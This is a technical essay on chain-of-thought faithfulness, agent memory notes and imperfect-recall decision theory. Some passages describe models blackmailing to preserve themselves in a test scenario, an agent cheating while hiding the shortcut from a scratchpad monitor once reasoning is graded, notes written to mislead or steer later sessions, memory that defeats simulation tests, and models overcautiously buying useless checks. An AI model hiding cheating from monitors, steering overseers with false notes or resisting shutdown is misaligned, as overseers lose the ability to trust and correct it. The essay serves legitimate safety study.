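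Whether the reasoning text affects the answer depends as much on the task as on the text's position. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) could often recover the model's final choice from the first part of its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that late reasoning was padding on tasks with simple answers, but that cutting it removed useful work on tasks with heavy computation. For decisions about whether to refuse a request, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) concluded that the reasoning text of four current models largely rationalises a decision already evident at the start. A causal diagram of the same AI model may therefore need the arrow from text to answer when the model does mathematics but not when it considers a harmful request.

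Results also depend on whether the model can respond to the change. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all of them had solved, then let each model continue. The edits included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "Wait". Recovery made the reasoning longer, by more than 200% on average after a Wikipedia passage.

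In the second diagram, this means that an edit to $Z_i$ changed the later steps, which then undid its effect on the answer. A stable answer in such an experiment therefore doesn't show that the text has no effect. The edit that most consistently lowered accuracy was a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far that kept its content. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style. About 8% of their next sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15% in unedited reasoning.

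Testing one line at a time can mislead for a similar reason. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or replacing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often write a deleted idea again further down, so they regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea stayed out. In a test scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A motive stated in a model's scratchpad may therefore have little to do with why the model acts.

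The effect of an edit also depends on who wrote the new text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the average effect was close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated from that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Experiments with handwritten edits therefore probably understate the influence of a model's own text.

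Text can influence an answer without describing the reasons for it. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected scratchpads that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of these scratchpads into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This effect is enough to justify an arrow from the scratchpad to the answer in an influence diagram, even though the text is a poor explanation of the model's choice.

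### A secret that has to last until the next turn

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied what a model loses when the scaffold deletes its scratchpad between turns. In Hangman, a host picks a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. A model playing host can pick a word in its scratchpad, but on the next turn it sees only the public conversation. The researchers tried this in November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3, whose interface displays a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini chose GALAXY on the first turn. When they asked whether the word contained an A, it reasoned about JUNGLE instead and said no.

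Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee both that it keeps to one secret and that the conversation doesn't reveal it. Suppose GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks about the letter A. The agent sees the same conversation whichever word is the secret, so it says yes with the same probability $q$. It is right with probability $q$ if the word is GALAXY and $1 - q$ if the word is JUNGLE, and these cannot both be 1.

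The proof requires that the secret can vary while the conversation stays the same. An agent that always picked the same word, or derived it from the opening message by a fixed rule, could work it out again on every turn and never contradict itself.

In the experiment, a program played four turns against the model, and the researchers copied the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the conversation and included the revealed word. A run counted as consistent only if the model confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not already given the word away. The table gives the percentage of consistent runs, with 50 runs per entry.

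| What the model could read on later turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| A private note, rewritten when the model chose | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |

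The existing memory systems did no better than the conversation alone because they stored only what the two players had said, and neither player had said the word. Keeping all the reasoning adds the missing information link from the first turn's scratchpad to later decisions. A private note adds the same link in about a tenth of the length.

The link was not always enough in a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The note rewritten every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's result from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 18%. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness in its public replies.

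### When the reward depends on the text

When training rewards only correct answers, two scratchpads that lead to the same answer earn the same reward. If a grader also scores the text, the reward becomes

$$R = \mathbb{1}[a = a^*] + \lambda\, g(z),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer, $g(z)$ is the grader's score for scratchpad $z$, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The diagram now has an arrow straight from the text to utility. Even the version with a single decision needs a node for the text, and the agent has a reason to shape that text whether or not it affects the answer.

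Suppose a coding agent can either solve a task honestly or pass the tests with a forbidden shortcut, and a grader subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure) whenever the scratchpad mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Chance of passing | Expected reward, text ungraded | Expected reward, text graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut, planned in the scratchpad | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
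| Shortcut, never mentioned | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent does best to plan the shortcut openly when the scratchpad isn't graded. Grading makes it optimal to take the shortcut but leave it out of the text, so the agent still cheats and a monitor reading the scratchpad no longer detects it. If the agent needed the text to work out the shortcut, and had only a 0.50 chance of passing without that text, grading would make the honest solution optimal. Whether grading prevents cheating or hides it therefore depends on how much the agent's answer relies on the text.

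OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning text because of this risk. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had done so by accident while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the text, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis and pointed out that Anthropic had also graded reasoning by accident.

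Deliberately grading the scratchpad can change its text a great deal. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on puzzles and gave correct answers an extra reward if the reasoning appeared to have influenced them. One version of the reward used Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. The model learned to write an average of 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 when the reward depended only on the answer, and just 27% of its scratchpads explicitly derived the answer. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the answer was closer to a guess because the text contained so little information, and a guess changes easily when someone cuts the text. Another version rewarded answers that changed when the researchers inserted mistakes, and the share of scratchpads in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. Either test would mislead a modeller deciding whether these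 models' scratchpads need a node, because training had optimised the text to pass it.

Yu and colleagues' own reward measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the steps are shuffled without changing their content. With this reward, the scratchpads stayed long, at 1,762 tokens, and accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% with the answer-only reward. The model also became more sycophantic.

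A limit on length can create a path from text to utility even if no grader judges the content. OpenAI's 2025 study lists such limits among the pressures that might make reasoning less useful to monitors, although two of the company's large training runs showed no material decline. In the arithmetic example, writing the working instead of filler raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3. If each line carries a penalty, the working is worth writing only if its total penalty exceeds the filler's by less than 0.3.

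## Forgetting, and what a note to oneself is worth

A note an agent leaves for a later session is worth the difference between what the agent can achieve with it and without it. To work out that difference, we need a model of what the agent can do when it forgets. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied players who forget, and influence diagrams can also represent them.

### Diagrams that allow forgetting

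An agent has perfect recall if it knows, at each decision, everything it observed and chose earlier. In a diagram, this means that we can order its decisions $D_1, \dots, D_m$ so that

$$\mathrm{Pa}_{D_j} \cup \{D_j\} \subseteq \mathrm{Pa}_{D_k} \quad \text{for all } j < k.$$

Traditional influence diagrams assumed perfect recall and often left out the arrows for it. In a limited-memory influence diagram, a decision can depend only on the nodes that have an arrow into it. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, give the example of a breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it. Each month a vet gives the pig an imperfect test for a disease, and the breeder decides whether to treat the pig. The breeder keeps no records, so each treatment decision has a single information link, from that month's test. The two-session diagram of a notes file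 is also a limited-memory diagram, because decisions in session 2 can depend only on what the context $C_2$ contains.

### Why notes break the standard criteria

Nilsson and Lauritzen solve such diagrams backwards. They find the best rule for the last decision, replace that decision with a chance node that follows the rule, and move on to the decision before it. This works only if the best last rule is the same whatever rules the agent followed earlier. Sufficient recall, also called solubility, is the condition that some ordering of the decisions has this property at every step. To state it formally, we give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$, which stands for its decision rule, and require

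$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid \mathrm{Pa}_{D^i} \cup \{D^i\},$$

where $\Pi^{<i}$ are the rules of the earlier decisions and $U(D^i)$ the utilities downstream of $D^i$. Perfect recall guarantees this condition, but an agent can also meet it after forgetting things that no longer matter.

The notes file does not meet it. Suppose session 2 of the server example reads the word "north". It should pick the north server if session 1 writes down the server that works, and the south server if session 1 writes down the one that is broken. In the graph, the path $\Pi_{W_1} \rightarrow W_1 \leftarrow O_1 \leftarrow S_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$ is open, because session 2 observes something downstream of the collider $W_1$. Solving for session 1 first does not help, since what it should write depends on how session 2 will read it. If the note always reaches session 2, its success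 rates are:

| Session 1 writes | Session 2 picks the server named | Session 2 picks the other one | Session 2 always picks north |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working server | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The broken server | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always "north" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A method that improves one rule at a time can get stuck in the bottom right corner, where neither session can do better by changing only its own rule. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they learned in training what a sentence like "the north server works" means. That training helps less when the note is a bare flag or a private abbreviation.

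The standard test for the value of information has the same limitation. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the single-decision test to several decisions. The method removes any information link $X \rightarrow D$ that fails the single-decision test and repeats until no more links fail, because removing one link can make another useless. A chance node can have positive value of information for $D$ exactly when its link to $D$ survives. The proof builds a model in which the last decision must pass on what it observes, then shows that the decision before it must do so too, and so on back to $D$. This argument needs sufficient recall, because without it the best rule for the last decision could depend on the rules for earlier decisions.

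Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, studied which information links are valuable in diagrams without sufficient recall. In their simplest example, the first decision is in effect a note to the second. The first decision observes a coin toss, the second observes only the first decision, and the utility is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The best expected utility is 1 with the link between the decisions and 0.5 without it. They proved that in a broad class of such graphs, every information link is valuable in some model. They left open whether Lee and Bareinboim's criterion, the best existing one, detects every worthless link.

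One of their constructions also shows that an observation can be worthless when a second channel carries the same information. The agent did not need to observe a certain variable because another of its decisions, a single bit, could convey the answer. The observation became valuable once there was more than one bit to convey. Similarly, a note about the working server is worth nothing if session 1's bug fix already makes it clear from the code which server works.

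### Forgetful agents and absent-minded agents

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of lacking perfect recall. A forgetful agent doesn't know what it observed or chose at an earlier decision, while an absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already faced the present decision. Both appear as a missing arrow in an ordinary diagram, but adding a mechanism variable for each decision rule shows the difference. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, so it can plan to act differently at each. An absent-minded agent has one rule node $\Pi_D$ with arrows to several decisions, and each arrow represents an independent draw from the same distribution.

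Two sessions of a language model have the absent-minded structure if they run on the same weights and start from an identical context. The weights and the context fix the probabilities of every output, so no policy can make the first session likely to do one thing and the second another. This happens, for example, when an agent crashes before saving anything and the scaffold restarts it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) likewise suggests treating many running copies of the same source code as one agent with imperfect recall.

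Even with shared weights, the policy can treat the two sessions differently if one of the contexts contains a date, a session counter or a note, and the model responds to the difference.

In Fox and colleagues' example of a forgetful agent, Bob plays a coin-matching game against Alice. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, when he no longer remembers it. If his two choices differ, he loses.

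If Bob picks heads or tails at random each time, his choices agree half the time and he wins half of those games, so his chance of winning is 1/4. That is the most he can guarantee without a note. If he always chose heads, his choices would agree, but Alice would learn to expect heads and win every game. If Bob instead tosses a coin for his first choice, writes down the result and repeats it on the day, he wins half the time whatever Alice does. The note helps because it records Bob's own past choice, not a fact about the world.

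Game theorists sometimes give such a player a mixed policy, where it randomises once at the start and follows the resulting plan at every decision. Fox and colleagues draw this as an extra node with arrows to both of Bob's decisions. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse a penalty shoot-out with the same structure but exclude mixed policies, arguing that they amount to a form of memory. That is the right choice for an agent without a store, because nothing would carry the result of the initial draw to the second decision.

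Without an opponent, Bob could settle on heads in advance and would need no note. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave past decisions out of their theorem because an optimal agent can fix its earlier choice and never need to look it up. But a language model's choices can vary between runs. Suppose session 1 picks one of two equally good file formats at random, and session 2 must use the same one. Without a note, session 2 guesses right half the time, so a note raises the success rate from 0.5 to 1. The theory assigns the note no value because an optimal policy would always pick the same format.

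### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem about absent-mindedness comes from the game theorists Piccione and Rubinstein. A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, the driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for taking neither. A coding agent would face the same problem if two sessions began with the same context and it had to run a database migration only in the second, after a backup had finished.

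The driver continues with the same probability $p$ at both junctions. It reaches the second exit and takes it with probability $p(1-p)$, and passes both with probability $p^2$, so its expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The derivative, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff is 4/3. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver does better by randomising, which a single agent with perfect recall never needs to do.

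Now let the driver leave a note whenever it continues, and let the note survive until the second junction with probability $q$. A driver who finds the note takes the exit and receives 4. (Real models may misread or ignore a note.) A driver who finds no note sees what it saw at the first junction, so it again continues with probability $p$, which pays $4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p$ on average. The expected payoff is

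$$V_q(p) = p\,\big[\,4q + (1-q)(4-3p)\,\big] = 4p - 3(1-q)p^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^* = \dfrac{2}{3(1-q)}$. This is at most 1 when $q \le 1/3$, and substituting it gives a payoff of $\dfrac{4}{3(1-q)}$. For larger $q$, the payoff rises all the way to $p = 1$, so the driver should always continue when it sees no note. The best payoff is therefore

$$V(q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{3(1-q)} & \text{if } q \le 1/3, \\[2mm] 1 + 3q & \text{if } q > 1/3. \end{cases}$$

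| Chance that the note survives | Best probability of continuing without a note | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

Even a note that gets lost two times in three raises the payoff by half, from 4/3 to 2. The driver also no longer needs to randomise. Finding no note is some evidence that the driver is at the first junction, where continuing gives it a chance of finding the note later.

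### How much recall can be worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's utility with perfect recall divided by its utility without it. Perfect recall here restores only what the player once saw or did. With optimal play, the value of recall is $4 \div \tfrac{4}{3} = 3$ in the driver example and $1 \div 0.5 = 2$ in the server example.

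For a single player who plays optimally, the value can exceed 1 only if the problem contains chance events or absent-mindedness. Berker and colleagues bound the contribution of each. For absent-mindedness, they compute a coefficient $\alpha(z)$ for each outcome $z$. If the path to $z$ passes through the same situation several times, $\alpha(z)$ is the probability of taking the right actions there when the player randomises in the proportions that the path requires. The second exit requires continuing once and exiting once, so its coefficient is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Without chance events, the value of recall is at most

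$$\frac{\max_z u(z)}{\max_z \alpha(z)\,u(z)}.$$

For the driver this gives $4/1 = 4$, above the true value of 3. The bound can be exact, and the value can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, a player must choose left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half, but the player's memory is wiped after every round. With ten rounds, the player succeeds with probability 1/1024 without recall and always succeeds with recall.

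For problems with chance events but no absent-mindedness, the bound is a branching factor. For a single chance event, this is the number of possible results. The server example has two possible results and reaches the bound exactly. If a problem has both chance events and absent-mindedness, the bound on the value is the branching factor divided by the smallest coefficient.

Recall can also do harm when someone else is deciding whether to trust the agent. In another example from the paper, Alice can let an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it may well be caught if it tries to steal, so it behaves honestly throughout and Alice trusts it. A bot with perfect recall would behave well during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice foresees this and doesn't hire it, which leaves both worse off, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large.

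A single player who plays optimally is never worse off for remembering more, since it can ignore what it remembers. But a player may instead settle on an equilibrium, a policy that can't be improved by changing its behaviour in any one situation, even if changing several at once would help. Berker and colleagues construct a problem in which the only equilibrium without recall yields a utility of 1, while perfect recall adds a second that yields almost nothing. A stricter definition of equilibrium excludes the bad policy under perfect recall, but doesn't always exclude such policies when the player regains only part of what it forgot.

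Computing these quantities is hard. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest gain that extra information could bring under any non-negative payoffs. For each policy that uses the information, they draw a graph of the outcomes it can reach, joining two outcomes if no single policy without the information could reach both. The largest gain is the maximum fractional chromatic number of these graphs, which is a relaxed count of the colours needed so that joined outcomes have different colours. In the server example, the two successes are joined, so the largest gain is 2. Five outcomes joined in a cycle give 5/2.

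For a player that has perfect recall but lacks some information about the world, deciding whether full information could bring at least a given gain is NP-complete. Deciding whether perfect recall could bring a forgetful player at least a given gain is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even without absent-mindedness, and computer scientists believe this makes it strictly harder than the question about information.

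Finding a good policy for a forgetful agent is itself hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that it is equivalent to maximising a polynomial, and the driver's $4p - 3p^2$ is a small example. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but the tiny cases among their 61 test problems. They therefore looked for policies that no small change would improve, and a family of algorithms called regret matching found these much faster than gradient descent did.

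### When the agent has to write the note itself

Under the definitions in both of Berker's papers, the player receives its recall without having to act. Recall lets the player tell more situations apart but doesn't change the sequence of events. An agent with a notes file must instead choose to write, may use resources to do so, and may lose the note. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025), a framework for agent memory, accordingly treats reading, adding and deleting items as decisions.

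If notes contain only what the agent itself saw or did, and writing them has no other effects, they still can't help more than perfect recall would, because an agent with perfect recall could imitate any policy that uses them. Notes can therefore at most triple the driver's payoff. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that if the memory is large enough and using the memory carries no penalty, the best policy based on only the current observation and the memory is as good as any policy, so notes can reach this limit.

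A perfectly reliable note is worth $4 - \tfrac43 = \tfrac83$ to the driver, who should not write one if doing so lowers the payoff by more than that. Peshkin and colleagues point out that if each write takes a time step and training discounts later rewards, the agent also loses a little reward whenever it writes. They suggest not discounting those steps.

The result that recall never hurts an optimal player also carries over, since the agent can always leave the file empty. The weaker equilibria are more troublesome. Suppose the driver never writes notes, continues with probability 2/3, and would drive on if it found a note. Starting to write notes would lower its payoff, because it would find the note and drive past the second exit. Changing how it responds to notes would make no difference, because there are none to read. A training method that makes only small improvements could therefore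 leave the driver at a payoff of 4/3, although 4 is available.

Finding an optimal policy is also still hard for an agent with a store, because an agent whose store holds nothing is a special case. The $\Sigma_2^p$ result does not transfer directly, because it compares two versions of a problem in which the agent never chooses what to keep. The 2024 paper has a closer match, a theorem about a player who can regain only a limited amount of recall. Choosing which part to regain is NP-hard, even with an oracle for optimal policies. An agent deciding what to put in a short notes file faces a similar choice.

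In the investment example, a forgetful bot that can secretly note "the trial is over" is no more trustworthy than one that remembers. Tewolde and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that testing an AI agent in simulation depends on the agent forgetting whether it has been in a simulation before. A memory store that carries over from testing to deployment would defeat such a test.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study the opposite choice, deciding to forget. The other players see a player forget, and that player remembers having forgotten something but not what it was. A buyer could then inspect a secret before paying for it and forget the secret if it declines to buy. The seller has reason to show the secret only if the buyer cannot keep a note of it. For software agents, Schlegel and Sun propose isolated hardware that enforces the deletion and proves to outsiders which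 code ran.

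## Notes that inform a later decision and notes that steer it

In the two-session diagram, a directed path runs from the write through the store and session 2's choice to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the store. The path test does not distinguish an agent that gains only by passing on facts, which has no reason to write misleading notes, from one that gains by pushing the next session towards a particular choice, which may have a reason to.

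### When informing is the only reason to write

Everitt and colleagues state a result that separates these cases in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. If every path from a variable to utility passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. In 2019, they had proved a version for diagrams with one decision. In their fitness-app example, more exercise would raise the user's fitness directly, whereas better step-counter firmware would raise it only by making the app's recommendation more accurate.

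A notes file involves two decisions, so the 2019 theorem does not cover it directly, but a short calculation leads to the same conclusion. Let $X$ be what session 1 knows, $f$ its rule for turning $X$ into a note $N$, and $Y$ whatever else session 2 observes. If session 2 knows $f$ and picks the best action given $N$ and $Y$, the expected utility is

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a) \mid N = f(X),\, Y\,\big]\Big].$$

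The note appears only as something session 2 conditions on, so only what it reveals matters. As in the server example, a reversed code works just as well if session 2 knows the code is reversed. If the note reveals nothing beyond $Y$, it adds nothing to the expected utility.

A writer informs a reader if it gains because the reader's choice can now depend on a fact that the reader lacked. It steers the reader if it gains from the choice itself, and would still gain if the reader already had every fact the writer has. For a notes file, informing is the only reason to write if three premises hold:

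- Session 2 has the same utility as session 1.
- Session 2 responds optimally to what it reads.
- Nobody else reads the notes and then does something that affects utility.

The diagram in which one agent makes both choices assumes that both serve the same utility and that session 2 responds optimally. The modeller still has to check that every path from the store to utility passes through session 2's choice.

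Everitt and colleagues apply the result to an agent that uses data from its user to learn what the user wants. They assume that the data affect the world and the reward only through the agent's actions, and carry no information about how the world works. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about what the user wants. They point out that even this can be harmful, for example if the agent interrogates the user forcefully. An agent whose only reason for writing notes is to inform its later sessions could likewise save a password or a user's private details because they might be useful later.

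### A note about risk

Suppose an agent changes a program in session 1 and estimates the probability $p$ that the change is broken. In session 2, the agent must either ship the change or check it first. Shipping earns a reward of 1 if the change is sound and −4 if it is broken, so the expected reward is $1 - 5p$. Checking gives 0.8 either way, so the agent should check whenever $p$ is above 0.04.

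If half of all changes have a risk of 0.02 and half have a risk of 0.3, session 2's best policy without notes is to check every change, which earns 0.8. With accurate notes, it ships the safer half without checking and earns 0.85 on average, so the information in the notes is worth 0.05.

The table gives the expected payoff for two kinds of reader when a change has a risk of 0.3. Both believe the note.

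| Risk given in the note | Optimal reader | Reader that checks only at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accurate) | checks, 0.8 | ships, −0.5 |
| 0.6 (exaggerated) | checks, 0.8 | checks, 0.8 |

Exaggeration gains nothing with the optimal reader, but it gains 1.3 with the reader whose threshold is too high. In the second case, session 1 has a reason to write something false even though both sessions have the same goal.

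To generalise, let $u(a, p)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ at true risk $p$, and $r(q)$ the action session 2 takes when the note gives the risk as $q$. The most that session 1 can gain by misstating the risk is

$$G(p) = \max_{q}\, u(r(q), p) - u(r(p), p).$$

For an optimal reader, $r(p)$ is already the best action, so $G(p) = 0$ at every risk. For other readers, the gain depends on where their mistakes lie:

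| True risk | Gain if the reader checks only from 0.5 | Gain if the reader checks from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the reader is overcautious (right-hand column), session 1 has a reason to understate the risk. This analysis uses the drawing in which the later session is a chance node with assumed policy $r$.

An accurate note can also steer. Session 1 could write "risk 0.3, check before shipping" and gain the same 1.3 if session 2 follows the advice. This is still steering, because session 2 would have shipped the change if it had read only the figure. Unlike the accurate note, a false figure could also mislead a later session that takes it from the store for another purpose, such as deciding which part of the program to rewrite, though the example leaves this out. Du makes the general point that one bad write can pollute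 the store for many later steps.

### If the reader learns to discount

Session 2 might find out that session 1 exaggerates and discount what it reads. An optimal reader that takes "0.6" to mean 0.3 still checks, so nothing changes. The reader with the threshold of 0.5 now ships, and the payoff falls back to −0.5, the same as with an accurate note. Discounting removes the gain from exaggeration but doesn't correct the misplaced threshold that made exaggeration worthwhile.

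A language model with frozen weights would also need some way to learn about the exaggeration. In a fresh session, it can't infer from a note of "0.6" alone that the true figure is 0.3. It could infer this if the store also contained earlier estimates and their outcomes, for example that only 30% of the changes marked 0.6 were broken. Otherwise, any correction must come from training or the prompt.

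Wrongly discounting a note can also lower the expected payoff. Suppose an accurate note gives the risk as 0.06, and an otherwise optimal reader halves it out of suspicion. The reader then ships, for an expected payoff of 0.7, when checking would have given 0.8.

People make both kinds of mistake. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some receivers trusted messages too much, although they knew the sender's incentives, and others gave messages too little weight. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether language models share these biases.

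Once session 2 adjusts how it reads notes to fit session 1's habits, the modeller needs the diagram that treats the sessions as separate players in a game. A reader that interprets every note correctly but checks only above a threshold of 0.5 behaves exactly like a reader with different payoffs.

### A reader with different aims

Suppose session 2 works for another user, who loses less from a broken release. For this user, shipping has a payoff of 1 if the change is sound and −1 if it is broken, and checking has a payoff of 0.2. Session 2 now prefers to ship when the risk is below 0.4. Session 1's payoffs are the same as before. Let the true risk be 0.02, 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability. Both sessions prefer shipping at 0.02 and checking at 0.6, but at 0.3 session 1 prefers checking and session 2 prefers shipping.

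Session 1 would not keep writing exact notes if session 2 believed them. Session 2 would ship whenever it read "0.3", so session 1 would write "0.6" when the risk was 0.3. Vaguer notes can be stable. Suppose session 1 writes "low" for a risk of 0.02 and "high" for both 0.3 and 0.6. After "high", the average risk is 0.45, so session 2's expected payoff from shipping is only 0.1, and it checks instead. Neither session can then do better by changing its own rule.

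| What session 2 learns | Session 1's average payoff | Session 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.53 | 0.39 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| The exact risk | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The vague note both informs session 2 and steers it. Session 1 benefits from the vagueness because session 2 would ship at a risk of 0.3 if it knew the exact risk.

Game theorists call messages of this kind cheap talk, since sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs and nothing enforces their truth. The example follows a pattern that Crawford and Sobel established in 1982. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), messages can be informative when interests partly agree, but they distinguish only broad groups of possibilities. If interests conflict enough, the predicted outcome is "babbling", where the messages carry no information. In a related case from Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering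 paper, an agent gains by influencing a later action because that action will serve a changed reward function.

Penalising misleading messages does not necessarily weaken the incentive to steer. In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), a sender who faces heavier penalties for deception writes more informative messages. The receiver's beliefs then respond more strongly to each message, which gives the sender more reason to bias it. The same could happen with a notes file, because a false entry has more effect when later sessions have good reason to trust the file.

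### Other people and programs that read the notes

Suppose session 2 is optimal and shares session 1's aims, but a manager also reads the notes. The manager assigns an extra engineer to any change with a stated risk of 0.5 or more, and the engineer's help adds 0.1 to the payoff. If the note states the risk as 0.3 or as 0.6, session 2 checks the change in either case. But the manager assigns the engineer only if the note exaggerates the risk as 0.6, and this raises the payoff from 0.8 to 0.9.

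The diagram needs a node $H$ for the help and a path $M_2 \rightarrow H \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$. This path bypasses $A_2$, so it creates a reason to steer the manager no matter how the modeller draws session 2. The manager's response can be a chance node if the modeller assumes it follows a fixed rule. If the manager has separate aims and may learn to discount the notes, the response should be another player's decision.

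In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed a question-answering system with the same structure. The system earns a reward when its answer turns out to be correct, and people read the answer and act on it. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world through its readers. A coding agent that earns credit for accurate forecasts in a shared notes file would have the same incentive. If a grader reads the file, the path from the notes to utility is even shorter.

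The scaffold's search tool also reads the notes, but it affects utility through session 2's context and choice. *Decision Context* (2026) found that a formatting rule such as "include USD" has no measurable similarity to the requests it applies to, so a search by meaning can miss it. If session 1 adds words that make the search find the rule, it is still informing session 2's decision, because session 2's context becomes more informative.

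### How current models read notes

A modeller can look at how a system is set up to find out whose instructions each session follows and who else has access to the store. Two sessions working on one user's task may well share an objective, but that is less certain when the notes reach a code reviewer. Finding out whether a model responds optimally to what it reads requires experiments, and the results differ a great deal between models.

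*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) has the closest test to the shipping decision. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios in which the model can rely on a partner's work, check it or help, and computed the best choice at each of three stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

Many of the errors were on the side of caution. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 cases where no test was worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped tests that were worth their price. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities, some errors disappeared and new ones appeared, so an accurate figure in a note does not guarantee a good decision.

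Other experiments tested directly for the misplaced threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline difficult questions, with a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers. Answering is optimal only if the chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

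The models' stated confidence was still useful. When Wang and colleagues applied the optimal threshold to that confidence outside the model, GPT-5-mini's normalised score on one set of questions rose from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more. In the shipping example, a scaffold that similarly applied the threshold of 0.04 to the figure in the note would remove the agent's reason to exaggerate in session 1.

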